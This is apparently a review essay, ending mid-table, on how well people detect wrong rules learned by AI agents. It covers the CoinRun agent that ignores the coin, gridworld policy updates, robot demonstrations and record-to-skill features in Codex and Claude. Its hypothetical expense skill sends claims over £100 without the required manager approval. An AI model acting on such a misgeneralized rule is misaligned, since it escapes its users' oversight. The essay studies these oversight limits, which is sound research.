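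Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the expected reward by type, not by time. Their agents estimated a separate total for each type of reward, such as eating a normal pill or eating a blue ghost, and chose moves by the sum:

Q = Q(normal pills) + Q(power pills) + Q(blue ghosts) + Q(dying).

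Some participants saw these parts as labelled bars beside a still from the game. Others watched short videos without bars. Everyone then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither. The bars significantly improved accuracy for both Pac-Man (159 participants) and a driving game (127 participants). Participants who saw bars were right more often than those who watched videos of important moments, but they were not noticeably more confident.

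This result differs from that of Towers and colleagues, whose participants did better with a video than with predicted rewards. The difference may arise because bars with labels such as "eating power pills" come close to giving the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may have suited the task too well. The bars also failed when an agent's preferences were nearly equal. At most 31% of participants in any group recognised that one agent valued blue ghosts more than normal pills, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers.

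A more basic limitation of labelled bars for detecting a wrong rule is that they can show only the types of reward the designers defined. The CoinRun agent would have had a single bar, labelled "coin", even while it ran past the coin towards the wall.

### From a goal to behaviour and back

People seem to find it much easier to predict behaviour from a goal than to work out the goal from behaviour. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested both with simple tasks for a delivery robot, a robot that stacks blocks and a self-driving car. Most of their participants had never taken an AI course.

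Fifteen people read either a goal, written as a list of facts that should be true at the end, or a table of rewards for particular actions. They then chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards, but the difference was not significant. Most found the goals easier and more intuitive, so their preferences again predicted their performance poorly.

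Another 15 people did the reverse, watching a behaviour and writing a goal and a reward table that would produce it. About 18% of the goals and 47% of the reward tables were correct. A typical mistake was to include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal, although the robot puts it down before the end. When the researchers marked in the videos which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward tables right.

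Choosing one of three videos is easier than writing a specification, but the results still suggest a practical way to check an agent. A tool could have the user predict what an agent with her intended goal would do in a new situation, then show her what the actual agent does, rather than have her state the agent's goal. The situation would still have to be a separating case, and none of these studies tested such a tool.

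Reading a reward table correctly would not expose a wrong rule like the CoinRun agent's, because the rewards themselves were correct.

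## Gridworld agents: judging whether feedback made the agent worse

After a user corrects an agent, she has to decide whether to keep the new version or go back to the old one. She only has to judge which version comes closer to what she wants, whereas participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study had to name the agent's goal. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people make this choice. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched a replay of the situation they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time. People who watched a situation chosen to bring out the difference between the versions were right 72.7% of the time.

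### How corrections changed the agent

The agent moved around a gridworld, a simulated board of square tiles, for up to 70 steps. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball. Participants all learned the same intended scoring rule at the start: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for each step.

The researchers trained six policies beforehand, each with different values for the balls and the lava. A participant's corrections made the system switch to another of these policies rather than retrain the agent. Each of the five rounds went as follows.

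1. The participant watched the current agent play on a board.
2. She went through the run and gave the action she preferred wherever she disagreed with the agent.
3. The system counted how many of her corrections so far matched each candidate policy's preferred action, and picked the policy with the most matches.
4. In three of the four groups, she watched the old and new policies play side by side.
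5. She accepted the new policy or kept the old one.

Suppose a user has made ten corrections, and one policy matches eight of them while another matches six. The system picks the first. But the count leaves out every step where she was happy with the old agent, so a policy can match all ten corrections and still make new mistakes on those steps. This is one way an update can make the agent worse.

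Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They did not select people for technical knowledge, so most were probably end users. The four groups differed in what they saw after an update:

- **No replay** (69 people). A message announced the update, and the system adopted it automatically.
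- **Same board** (62 people). Both policies played on the board the participant had just corrected.
- **Random board** (76 people). Both played on a board drawn at random from a varied set of 18.
- **Contrasting board** (73 people). Both played on the board where their scores differed most.

### Harmful and helpful updates

The researchers judged each choice in two ways, by the policies' scores on the corrected board and by their average scores on all 18 boards.

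| Update | Basis for the right choice | Same board | Contrasting board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Average over 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Helpful | The corrected board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |

"Harmful" here includes updates that made no difference. Both gaps are statistically significant, but the analysis probably overstates the certainty because it appears to treat every choice as independent, although each person made up to five. A gap of 31 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

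The same-board group was better at judging whether an update had helped on that board, unsurprisingly, since they had just seen the result there. But across all 18 boards, the contrasting group made the right choice significantly more often than each of the other groups.

The no-replay group accepted every update, and 65% of those updates helped across the boards. A user who does the same is right 65% of the time without looking at anything, but she never catches a harmful update. If 35% of updates are harmful, a user who catches 42.0% of them has to accept at least 77% of the helpful ones to be right as often, while one who catches 72.7% has to accept only 61%. These thresholds are approximate, because each update depended on earlier choices and the share of harmful updates may have differed between groups.

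Accepting everything also led to worse agents. The final agents in the no-replay group averaged 8.11 points across the boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 9.77 in the contrasting group. The 1.66-point gap between the no-replay and contrasting groups is slightly less than the value of one green ball.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a game for a bonus. The contrasting group delegated most often, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02), and the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. More convincingly, people in the contrasting group who delegated had significantly better agents than those in the group who chose to play, a pattern no other group showed. This suggests that their trust was better calibrated,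 although it does not show that each person who delegated would have scored lower by playing.

Participants' satisfaction with the replays did not reflect any of this. Average ratings were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for the random board, with no significant differences. The same-board group even agreed more strongly that the replay had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

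### Why the corrected board is a poor test

The system picks a new policy because it matches the user's corrections, then replays it on the board where she made the latest ones. The replay therefore mostly confirms that the selection worked. Suppose she corrected the agent for walking past a blue ball, and two of the six policies now fetch it, but only one of them avoids lava. If there is no lava near the ball, both look equally good in the replay. To tell them apart, she needs a separating case, such as a board with lava between the agent and a ball.

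Solomon and colleagues also blame a tendency to assume that feedback helps. They had told participants that updates could make the agent worse, yet the same-board group still chose wrongly in 58% of harmful cases. But many of these participants may have accepted an update because the replay showed a real improvement on the corrected board. In the no-replay group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board, but only 65% helped across all boards. So at least 9% of updates helped on the corrected board without helping overall, which is about a quarter of the harmful ones.

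Other experiments suggest that people can misjudge a system's progress in both directions. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this with systems that never changed. In the first experiment, 107 people checked a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. The researchers told some of them that it was learning from their feedback. Participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first and last rounds, and being told that it was learning made no significant difference.

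By contrast, both 144 online workers and 94 computing students thought a text classifier that was also right 80% of the time was improving. The students saw the rounds in different orders, so easier texts at the end cannot explain the result. People who gave no feedback and had not been told about any updates perceived the same improvement, so believing in the power of their own feedback can't be the whole cause.

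Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember obvious mistakes about faces but gradually come to accept the words a classifier treats as important. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. An earlier study, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), found that giving feedback lowered trust in the face detector even when the detector improved. The expanded 2026 experiment found no significant effect on trust, although people who had corrected the detector's boxes by hand rated its change over time more negatively. Users who watch two versions side by side at least don't have to judge progress from memory.

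### The contrasting board depends on the right answer

Solomon and colleagues' software could find the contrasting board because it had the true scoring rule, which let it score both policies and look for the largest gap. A deployed system does not have the user's intended rule in this form. If it did, it could compare the policies' average scores and reject a harmful update without asking her. The experiment therefore shows how much a well-chosen case can help, but not how a deployed system would find one.

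Even with the true rule, the largest gap can mislead. Suppose a new policy gains 5 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. Its average falls by about 0.7 points, but the contrasting board is the one where it improved. Cases like this may account for some of the harmful updates that the contrasting group accepted.

### HIGHLIGHTS: moments that matter to the agent

Two older methods choose what to show without the user's scoring rule. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the agent's own estimates of future reward, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

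I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

If a Ms. Pac-Man agent in an empty corridor expects 310 points from going left and 300 from going right, the importance is 10. If there is a ghost on the right and the estimates are 300 and 40, the importance is 260. In the study, HIGHLIGHTS built a video summary in four steps.

1. The agent plays 50 games, and the software calculates the importance of each situation it meets.
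2. The software keeps the five most important situations so far. A new one replaces the least important of the five if it scores higher.
3. After adding a situation, the software skips the next 50 steps so that the clips don't overlap.
4. Each situation becomes a clip of 40 steps, including 10 that follow it.

The five clips can look much alike, for instance if all show narrow escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one in the summary and replaces the old one if the new one is more important.

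Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did even better on the hardest pair.

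The clips from the start of play were most misleading for the pair of agents that differed most in skill, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. These clips resemble what a user sees if she watches an agent until she runs out of time, so judging an agent that way can mislead her.

Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people chose well. In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it has left out.

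Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But picking the more skilful player is a different task from noticing that a player has the wrong goal. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that earlier studies of such summaries had focused mainly on how proficient an agent seemed and whether to trust it.

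### DISAGREEMENTS: moments where two policies part

If two good agents act alike in the situations they rate as most important, their HIGHLIGHTS videos will look alike, however much the agents differ elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed DISAGREEMENTS to look for those differences directly.

1. One agent, the leader, plays. At every step, the software also asks the second agent's policy which action it would take.
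2. When the answers differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps (five or ten in the studies), and the software records where it ends up.
3. The software returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. After ten games, the agents swap roles.
4. The software ranks the disagreements by how far apart they led the agents, then shows the top five with both agents on screen.

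For the ranking, the software rescales each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1, so that they are comparable. The value V of a situation is the sum of both agents' estimates, and the importance of a disagreement is

|V(where the leader ends up) − V(where the second agent ends up)|.

Suppose the two agents rate the leader's final position at 0.9 and 0.8, and the second agent's final position at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is then (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the importance is 0 and the clip is excluded.

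In the first study, 74 people recruited online compared three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS picked the better one significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS. Many HIGHLIGHTS viewers rejected the best agent, which scored about twice as much as the others. Their comments suggest that they found it indecisive, and Amitai and Amir attribute this impression to a single clip of the frog hopping between logs. DISAGREEMENTS showed viewers what the other agent would have done in the same spot. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

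The second study is closer to the problem of wrong rules. Forty-five people compared cars on a simulated motorway and judged which car showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. It did somewhat worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. In the clips for that question, one car drove fast in an empty lane, which made it look less considerate than it was. DISAGREEMENTS helped people see which agent played better, but there is little evidence that it helped them identify an agent's goal.

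DISAGREEMENTS would suit choosing between an old and a new policy, because it needs no scoring rule and lets the user judge which is better. Solomon and colleagues drew on it but did not test it as a replacement for their contrasting board. Like FlashProg and pick, it would not reveal any fault that the candidates share, such as walking through lava.

### When there is no second policy

A user who has just taught an agent for the first time has no older version to compare it with. HIGHLIGHTS works with a single agent, but it relies on that agent's estimates of which moments are important, and an agent that has learned the wrong rule will misjudge these too. The CoinRun agent, for example, would probably estimate about the same reward whether or not it picked up the coin. The summary would then show narrow escapes from enemies and leave out the moment that reveals the error.

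A study of the video game Pong suggests that few users would notice that no clip shows the agent going for a coin. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) showed 72 participants, in six groups, sets of situations in which a policy supposedly considered its choice of action critical. The researchers made up these sets and planted at most one error in each. Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action trusted it significantly less than those who saw a faultless set. Those whose set lacked a critical situation trusted it about as much as those who saw the faultless set. They were somewhat more inclined to take over the controls, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.11).

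A user can also ask for the clips she wants. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool with menus for choosing how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For the motorway, the menus allow 30,000 different requests, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". In the paper's first study, lay people could understand and write such requests. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI found faults in agents more successfully with the tool than with HIGHLIGHTS. The fault-finding study in an earlier paper on the tool, *ASQ-IT* (2023), had eight people using the tool and five using HIGHLIGHTS, so that result was tentative at best.

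Such a tool lets a user investigate only what she already suspects. It also searches recordings of past play, whereas REGAE generates new test strings. If the coin was at the right-hand end of every recorded level, the tool can't show her a coin anywhere else.

Another possibility is to create the missing second policy. Solomon and colleagues' system already had rivals in the pre-trained policies that matched nearly as many corrections as the winner. DISAGREEMENTS could compare the winner with the runner-up to look for situations where the user's corrections had left the choice open, much as FlashProg compares its highest-ranked programs. None of these studies tried this. For an agent trained from scratch, someone would have to train the rivals too.

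## Robots and simulated teammates taught by demonstration

The gridworld participants chose between policies that researchers had trained beforehand. Someone who teaches a robot arm often starts from nothing. She grips the arm and guides it through the task, and the robot turns the recorded movement into a rule. Some robots learn directly which motion to make in which situation. Others first infer a scoring formula for movements and then pick whichever movement scores highest. This second approach is called inverse reinforcement learning, and a common version of the formula is

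score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the movement, such as the distance from a laptop or the tilt of a cup, and each weight w expresses how much that feature matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the usual assumption that people are more likely to demonstrate a movement the higher it scores:

P(movement) ∝ e^score.

The robot looks for weights that make the demonstrated movements much more probable than the alternatives. Several sets of weights can do this equally well.

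### A cup, a laptop and a spot on the table

Suppose a user wants the robot to carry coffee along a table without passing over her laptop, which stands at the 50-centimetre mark. She guides the arm around it three times. The robot records two features, the cup's distance from the laptop (L) and its distance from the 50-centimetre mark (M). In every demonstration the laptop is on the mark, so L = M and

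score = w_L × L + w_M × M = (w_L + w_M) × L.

Only the sum of the weights affects the score, so a given movement gets the same score whether the robot puts all the weight on the laptop, all of it on the mark, or half on each.

| Position of the laptop | Robot that avoids the laptop | Robot that avoids the mark |
|---|---|---|
| On the mark, as demonstrated | Goes around the laptop | Goes around the laptop |
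| A few centimetres further along | Goes around the laptop | Still clears the laptop, slightly off-centre |
| At the far end of the table | Goes around the laptop | Goes around an empty spot, then carries the coffee over the laptop |

A demonstration with the laptop at the far end would distinguish the two rules, but the user is unlikely to think of it because it seems obvious to her that the movement was about the laptop. If she only shifts the laptop a few centimetres, the robot's behaviour will continue to look correct.

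*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a robot that hands over a mug. One curved movement could mean "stay close to the person", "avoid the laptop", both, or just "move in curves". With five features, the user may want each one high, want it low or not care about it. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where the user cares about none of the features.

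Their method adds a spoken or written instruction to the demonstration. A language model works out which recorded details the instruction concerns, and training then penalises the robot for reacting to the others. If the user says only "stay away", the model compares her movement with the shortest path to infer what she was avoiding. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language. In the example above, "Stay away from the laptop" would make the intended rule clear, but "Stay away from there" would leave it ambiguous, because her detour looks the same whether she was avoiding the laptop or the place where it stood.

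### When teachers think they have shown enough

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested people with no background in robotics or machine learning. They scored each person's teaching by efficiency, defined as the share of test situations the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations.

In the first experiment, 30 people guided a small robot arm through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, most people gave too few demonstrations, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. When a screen showed the robot's path from every starting point, green for success and red for failure, everyone came close to full coverage. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since people apparently taught without feedback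 first. The feedback also relied on the software having a definition of success in the maze, which it would not have for a user's private wishes.

The second experiment is closer to real use. At a plant nursery, 36 workers taught a robot arm to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The workers had to judge the robot's attempts themselves, because nobody coloured the results for them. Each worker taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes each time, with one of four kinds of feedback.

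| Feedback while teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little or nothing | Demonstrations on the wrong plant | Plants the robot had not learned to pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 54 | 4 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the plant just shown | 13.9% | 51 | 0 | 619 |
| Robot tries plants the worker chooses | 15.3% | 39 | 3 | 485 |
| Robot tries the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 3 | 827 |

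The fixed set of five tests gave significantly higher efficiency than any other feedback. Repeating the last plant hardly helped, much as replaying the corrected board misled the gridworld participants. The repetition may have helped workers catch their own mistakes, since nobody in that group demonstrated on the wrong plant, but the numbers are very small. Workers who could test any plant they liked did little better than those with no feedback, so they also needed someone to choose informative tests for them.

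However, if the counts in the last column cover all 27 sessions in each group, robots taught with the five tests still could not pick about 31% of the plants, compared with 18% for robots taught without feedback. The efficiency score hides this difference because it favors stopping early. A robot that can pick 60 plants after three demonstrations scores 20%, while one that can pick 90 after six scores 15%. Sena and Howard suggest that workers either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so running five tests after every demonstration took about two minutes and left time for at most seven demonstrations in a session. The tests clearly helped people see where to demonstrate next, but there is less evidence that they helped people tell when the robot was ready.

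The workers as a whole also did not improve over their three sessions. Practice did help the 28 participants in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, by Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, who taught a robot arm four kinds of task, such as packing boxes and setting a table. Over time they got better at splitting a task into reusable pieces, taught faster and recorded fewer unnecessary pieces. Splitting helps prevent a wrong rule, because a robot that has learned to lay one place can set a table for any number of guests, while a robot taught with a single recording of a table for two may learn to lay two places every time.

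But after each task, participants watched a video of an expert teaching it in the best way, and no comparison group practised without the videos. Participants also never saw the robot perform what it had learned. The study shows that a few hours of training can improve demonstrations in a new task, but it could not show whether people get better at noticing what a robot has misunderstood.

### Watching the robot, or hearing what it is unsure about

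Some behaviour reveals more about a robot's objective than other behaviour. A self-driving car that merges into an empty lane looks the same whether it puts safety or speed first. With another car alongside, it has to cut in front or brake and merge behind. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, developed a method that picks up to ten such scenes. It models the viewer as someone who starts with many possible objectives in mind and updates their probabilities:

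P(objective | behaviour) ∝ P(objective) × P(behaviour | objective).

At each step, the method adds the scene that most increases the probability of the car's actual objective. A perfect reasoner would rule out every objective for which the car's path was not exactly the best one. People cannot judge paths that finely, so the researchers also tried models that keep an objective possible if the path is nearly the best one for it. Scenes chosen using one of these models helped people predict the car's behaviour in new situations significantly better than scenes chosen using the perfect-reasoner model. Results were best when the scenes also covered every strategy, including cutting in and holding back.

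This method needs only the learned objective, which the robot has, whereas the contrasting board in the gridworld study needed the user's true scoring rule. For the coffee robot, the method could pick a scene with the laptop away from the mark, if the designers had included such scenes. The user would then see the cup pass over her laptop. However, Huang and colleagues measured how well people predicted the car's behavior, not whether they noticed a wrong objective.

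Merker and colleagues tested whether watching a robot helps people correct it. Their robot arm had to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and people. The initial demonstrations did not reflect one of these aims. Twelve participants then gave more demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after being told which aim the robot was uncertain about.

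The researchers scored how well the robot's chosen movements served all four aims, from 0 for the worst available movement to 1 for the best, and measured how the score changed. Naming the neglected aim raised the score by 0.021, a small but statistically reliable gain. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot, which is practically the same (p = 0.966).

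Participants saw all four aims before each condition, so they knew what to look for, but watching the robot still did not help. They may have missed the fault, or seen it and not known how to demonstrate the correction. The study measured only the repair, so its results don't show which happened. The comparison also favoured the explanation, because the explanation always named the right aim and the robot gave extra weight to demonstrations that followed it. The participants had moderate experience with robots, so they may not represent end users.

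In ordinary use, the robot would have to find the neglected aim itself. Merker and colleagues have it check how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A user who cares about the distance to the laptop should keep it fairly constant. If it varies widely, she was either indifferent to it or not paying attention, so the robot asks her to demonstrate again with that distance in mind. In simulations, this worked better than asking about random features. The method would probably not expose the rule about the 50-centimetre mark, though, because the user kept a steady distance from the laptop and therefore from the mark. Neither feature would look neglected, so the robot would have no reason to ask for another demonstration.

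### Changing the scene until the robot succeeds

A user who has seen a robot fail may still misidentify the cause. In an example from *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), a household robot sent to fetch a mug crashes into the coffee table. It crashes because the mug is glass and the robot has only handled ceramic and metal ones, but a user might blame the table. The paper's system helps the user find the cause and correct it.

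1. The user reports that the robot failed and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. The system alters the scene in simulation, changing as little as possible, until the robot's actions match the demonstration. Here it turns the glass mug into a ceramic one.
3. The user sees the failure and the success side by side and says whether the difference should matter for the task.
4. If it should not, the system copies her demonstration with mugs of every material and retrains the robot on the copies.

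Twenty people, two of whom had worked with machine learning, judged 12 failures each in three simulated settings. They watched each failure and named the object and property they thought were responsible, then saw the altered scene and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three settings (p < 0.001). The gain was largest in the robot arm setting, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours.

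Part of the gain may come from having a second try, since everyone seems to have seen the altered scene after giving their first answer. The altered scene also nearly reveals the answer, because it differs from the original only in the property responsible. This makes the procedure a weaker test of people's reasoning, but it is useful in a tool.

A pilot study suggests that people need the altered scenes. Five people tried to pick out the properties that mattered without them, and none did better than chance. Two listed too many properties, to be safe, and the other three listed too few. Told to put an object on "the blue pan", those three named the colour but not the shape, because they took it for granted that the target would be a pan, just as the laptop's owner takes its position for granted.

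When a difference did matter for the task, participants said so 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the fourth step would have trained the robot to ignore something important, so the repair itself would have taught a wrong rule.

The process also begins only after the user notices a failure. If the robot carries her coffee around an empty patch of table and sets it down safely, she may well call that a success, and the system will never look for a cause. The system can also alter only the properties its designers listed. In the study, a computer supplied the correct demonstrations, so users' own mistakes in demonstrating could not affect the results.

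### A simulated soccer teammate

Explaining a demonstration aloud gives the system more information. Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, had 20 experienced soccer players without programming skills teach tactics to a simulated player. Wearing a mixed-reality headset on a lawn, they acted out a tactic twice among virtual players and explained it aloud. A model that processes language and images then wrote a program. Participants inspected the program as a decision flow (a diagram of actions joined by conditions) and watched three runs in which the simulated player performed the tactic and explained each step. They could give one round of feedback on the diagram and one on the runs.

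| What participants reported | Number |
|---|---|
| The decision flow was easy to understand and debug | 16 of 20 |
| The narrated runs were easy to follow | 20 of 20 |
| Correcting the system was easy | 18 of 20 |

| What changed after feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness: share of the participant's own decision flow that the program contained | +16.7 percentage points (12 people, p = 0.03) |
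| Correctness: participant's rating of the runs against a checklist | +6.9 percentage points (18 people, p = 0.10) |
| People whose program improved on neither measure | 7 of 20 |

The first programs averaged 77% for completeness and 70% for correctness. Nearly everyone found the programs easy to fix, but seven participants, a third of the total, did not improve theirs. In four of these seven cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that was never met, and the screen didn't show which condition it was. In another case, a participant finished with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short.

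Neither score measures how well participants detected errors. The researchers did not plant errors or count how many errors participants found. Participants rated the runs themselves, so a mistake they overlooked counted as correct behaviour. Completeness falls when the program is missing a step, but not when it contains an extra, wrong step.

One learned rule shows how a user could miss an error. A participant moved to the side of the field to lure a defender away, staying near the teammate with the ball, and said "move around here". The system learned only to move to the side, which allowed positions far from the teammate. A decision flow that reads "move to the side of the field" would look right to the participant, who had just said almost the same thing. The participant could see that a condition was missing only if the simulated player strayed too far during a run, which may not happen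 in three runs.

### Teachers with false beliefs

A robot can also learn the wrong rule because its user is wrong about the world. If she believes a safe shortcut is dangerous and always guides the robot the long way around, the robot may learn that she prefers long routes. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether such mistaken beliefs change what people teach.

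The 211 participants, most of whom had no background in AI, helped plan routes for an elf across a board with holes in it. The researchers told a random half that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery near the holes. They calculated the best routes using a penalty of 1 point per step and 100 per fall, with a one-in-three chance of slipping on slippery tiles. Crossing one slippery tile beside a hole therefore adds an average penalty of about 33 points, so a detour of a few extra steps is worthwhile on slippery ground but wasteful on stable ground.

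Participants rated the risk of walking along an edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, or placing obstacles to make the elf replan. What they had read changed how risky they thought the edge was, which changed all three kinds of feedback. Participants also demonstrated routes before the instructions, but the researchers used these only as a baseline. It is reasonable to guess that false beliefs affect demonstrations too, but this experiment did not test that.

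A wrong rule of this kind is especially hard for its teacher to catch because the robot does what she thinks it should do when it takes the long way around. A replay would only reassure her, and even a well-chosen new scene would not look wrong to her while she held that belief. She would have to see something walk safely along the edge to change her mind, and nobody in this study saw the elf carry out a planned route.

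### Agents that ask for help

If users miss wrong rules, the machine might detect unfamiliar situations and request help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, stood in for the human supervisor and chose the next move whenever the first agent requested help.

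The agent collected more coins when it could ask for help, but its requests were poorly timed. In one set of methods, it asked when it was unsure which move to make. Because it had learned to go right, it was rarely unsure until it reached the right-hand wall, so it mostly asked there, after it had already run past the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training.

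Other methods looked for unusual images or unusual patterns in the agent's internal processing. These did better, but none beat asking for help at random, which at least brought some help early in the level. For comparison, the researchers trained a system on the changed levels to decide when to ask. When it worked from the game image, it asked 11.4% of the time while a coin was visible and never otherwise. When it worked from the first agent's internal processing, its requests were unrelated to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably did not represent the coin at all, in which case no measure of its uncertainty could have flagged the problem.

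A human supervisor would have a harder job than the second agent, which could always identify a good next move. A person who gets a request at the wall sees a stuck agent and has to work out that the mistake happened much earlier, when the agent seemed confident.

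## AI agents that turn a screen recording into a reusable skill

Office workers can now teach an AI agent by performing a task and explaining it aloud, much as the soccer players taught their simulated teammate. OpenAI added a feature called Record & Replay to its Codex app on 18 June 2026, according to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). Anthropic added Record a skill to the Claude desktop app that summer. Both features turn a recording into a skill, a file of instructions in ordinary language that the agent can reuse.

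Vaughan sees these agents as doing what earlier macro recorders were meant to do. Those recorders repeated the exact clicks, so they failed when a window moved by a few pixels. A language model can usually find the right button wherever it is, but it still has to infer from a single recording what the user wants in other cases.

### What the user can read and edit

OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for the feature, describes a process of five steps.

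1. The user tells Codex the goal and which details may vary, then approves the recording.
2. She performs the task on her Mac while Codex records her actions and the contents of the windows.
3. Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result.
4. She can ask Codex to refine the draft.
5. Later, in a new conversation, she asks Codex to use the skill and supplies the values that are different this time.

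Claude records the screen, clicks and typing for up to about ten minutes, along with the user's voice if the microphone is on. It then shows a card with "Save" and "Dismiss" buttons, according to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*. The instructions are in a collapsed section labelled "Content", so the user can save the skill without reading them. Many users will probably do so, just as more than half of FlashProg's users ignored its description of the learned program.

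The user can still read and edit the skill later. Claude does not keep the video or audio, but it saves a set of screenshots, so she can compare the instructions with what she did. She can catch a step that Claude misread this way, but not a wrong rule, because a wrong rule by definition agrees with the recording.

If a recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. Like the gridworld participants, the user must then judge whether the update is an improvement, but she has only the text on the card to go by.

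Claude also selects skills automatically, using a description of at most 200 characters, and reads the full instructions only if it needs them. A skill can therefore specify the wrong conditions for its use as well as the wrong steps. According to Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, business users can share skills with colleagues, who can use them but not edit them. A colleague who finds a wrong rule has to ask the owner to correct it.

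OpenAI calls the skill "reusable context". On each run, the model reads the instructions along with the new request and works out its actions again. The learned rule is what the agent actually does, which the instructions only partly determine. CoScripter's English scripts had the same weakness.

Neither company explains how its model turns a recording into instructions, but *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does something similar. The system merges keystrokes into typed words and marks each click on a screenshot with a red cross. A model then describes what is on the screen, what the user seems to intend, what the user does and what should happen next. When one user typed "github" into a search bar, the model's description said that the user wanted to find and possibly open GitHub Desktop. This is a guess, and the system uses such descriptions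 to plan new tasks. The researchers measured how often the agent succeeded on 361 tasks, but not whether the person who made a recording would notice a wrong guess.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation also gives no figures on how often skills contain a wrong rule or how often users notice one.

### A hypothetical expense claim

OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* uses an expense report as an example and describes the resulting skill as "inspectable, editable". A user could inspect such a skill and still miss a wrong rule, as in the following hypothetical case.

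Suppose a company lets employees submit claims of up to £100 directly, but requires a manager's approval before they submit anything larger. An employee records herself claiming £12 for lunch, £18 for a taxi and £35 for a book. The skill might then read as follows:

- When to use it: the user wants to claim a work expense.
- Inputs: the receipt, the amount and the category.
- Steps: open the expenses page, start a claim, fill in the details, attach the receipt and press "Submit".
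- Check: the page shows "Claim submitted".

Every line matches what she did, but the rule is wrong because it sends every claim straight through.

| Claim | What the employee wants | What the agent does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
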